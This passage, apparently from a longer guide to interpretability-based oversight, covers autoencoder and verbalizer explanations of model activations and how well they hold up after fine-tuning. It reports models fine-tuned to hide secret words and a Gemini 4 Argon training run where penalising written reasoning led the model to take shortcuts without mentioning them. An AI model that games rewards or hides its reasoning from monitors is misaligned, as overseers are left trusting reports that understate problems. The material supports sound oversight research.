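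Suppose one dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The activation (3, 4) scores 3 and 4 in the first dictionary, and 5 and 0 in the second. Either pair of scores is enough to reconstruct the activation exactly. An overseer using the first dictionary would see two active features, while one using the second would see only one.

Researchers should train the autoencoder several times before writing a full entry, and prefer features that recur across runs. When a feature does not recur, it may be better to describe the whole region it lies in than to name each direction there.

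### Explanations after a model update

A new version of a model can also change the activations themselves. Training a natural language autoencoder is expensive, so it would help if overseers could keep using the old autoencoder. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested whether they can in October 2026, with autoencoders for four open models. They applied each autoencoder to fine-tuned versions of its model, which had received further training for a particular purpose. Most had learned to hide a secret word, with 20 different words for each model.

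To measure how far fine-tuning had moved an activation, they compared the activations of the two versions at the same point in the same text:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\text{squared distance between the new and old activations}}{\text{typical squared spread of the old activations}}$$

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means fine-tuning moved the activation about as far as the old model's activations typically vary on neutral prompts. The table gives the median shift for the versions with a secret word, and the average change in the fraction of variance explained (FVE).

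| Original model | Shift, neutral prompts | Shift, prompts about the secret | FVE change, neutral prompts | FVE change, prompts about the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | 0.300 | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | 0.263 | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | 0.516 | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | 0.720 | −0.075 | −0.309 |

The old autoencoders worked about as well as before on the Qwen and Gemma versions, but much less well on the Llama versions. Llama's activations had shifted the most, and its autoencoder's scores also fell more for each unit of shift. Those scores had started higher, however, so they remained close to the scores for the original Qwen model. The autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, a related model trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code. An old verbalizer may therefore still work after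 a light update, but a heavy update probably requires a new one.

These scores measure reconstruction, which is weak evidence that any particular claim is true. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also subtracted the old model's activation from the new one's, had the verbalizer describe the difference, and examined the words it used. For most versions with a secret, at least some descriptions named the right word, even when the activations came from before the user's message. The word "book" was less informative because the verbalizer mentioned it for every version.

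The method did less well on three Qwen versions that had learned to give harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. An AI agent that used the descriptions to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning scored 2.67 out of 5 on average. It scored 3.18 with an activation oracle, 3.55 with a method that needs no trained verbalizer, and 1.80 when it could only question the models. The descriptions typically opened with the style of a text, such as a blog article, and mentioned the subject only briefly. The agent mistook the recurring remarks about style for the main finding, and a human overseer might do the same.

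A simpler precaution is to keep the passages used for each entry and run them through every new version of the model. The results should be compared passage by passage, because the total can stay the same while the cases change. If a component fires on 400 passages both before and after an update, but only 300 are the same, a quarter of the old cases no longer apply. In the experiment on secret words, fine-tuning moved activations roughly three to five times as far on prompts about the secret as on neutral ones. The collection should therefore include passages about whatever the update was meant to change.

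An entry can also become outdated when someone invents a better test. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist. Each test result in an entry should have a date as well as a model version, so that readers know which tests were available at the time.

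### Rewarding explanations that overseers like

Rewarding explanations that overseers like and penalising those that worry them can teach a model to leave out the worrying parts. For example, if a model gains 5 points by using a shortcut, such as exploiting a flaw in an automatic test, but loses 8 points if its written reasoning mentions the shortcut, it scores highest by using the shortcut and not mentioning it.

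| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes no shortcut | 0 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 5 − 8 = −3 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 5 |

Training will favour the third row. Increasing the penalty won't change this, because the penalty never applies to a shortcut that the model doesn't mention. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone, since training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the highest reward.

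Something similar happened at Google by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise models' written reasoning.

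According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, the 61 per cent refers to the frequency of words associated with such shortcuts. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26 per cent more common. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. An overseer who relied on the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

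In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden during grading, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

This was written reasoning, which comes from the model under study. A separate verbalizer writes the descriptions of activations, so rewarding the verbalizer doesn't train the model itself to hide things. But it can still make the descriptions worse, as when Bazzani and Mossing's verbalizers became vague because they were rewarded for true statements throughout training.

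Blasi Núñez and colleagues saw a different side effect when they gave verbalizers a bonus for naming the secret word. With Qwen, the share of descriptions that named the word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent for secrets that had not appeared in training. But words suggesting that the model was hiding something, such as "hint" or "secret", became less common, by 9 percentage points on average and 56 at the worst position. An overseer reading these descriptions would therefore be less likely to learn that the model was keeping a secret. With Gemma, the share that named the word rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent, and mentions of concealment became more common.

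Using the descriptions to train the model under study would be riskier still. If a developer penalised the model whenever a description mentioned deception, training might produce activations that the verbalizer describes in harmless terms. Google's result makes this plausible but does not show that it would happen with activations. It is safer to use a description to find the cause of a problem, as Anthropic did with the mismatched translations in Claude's training data, and then correct the cause without rewarding the model for a better description.
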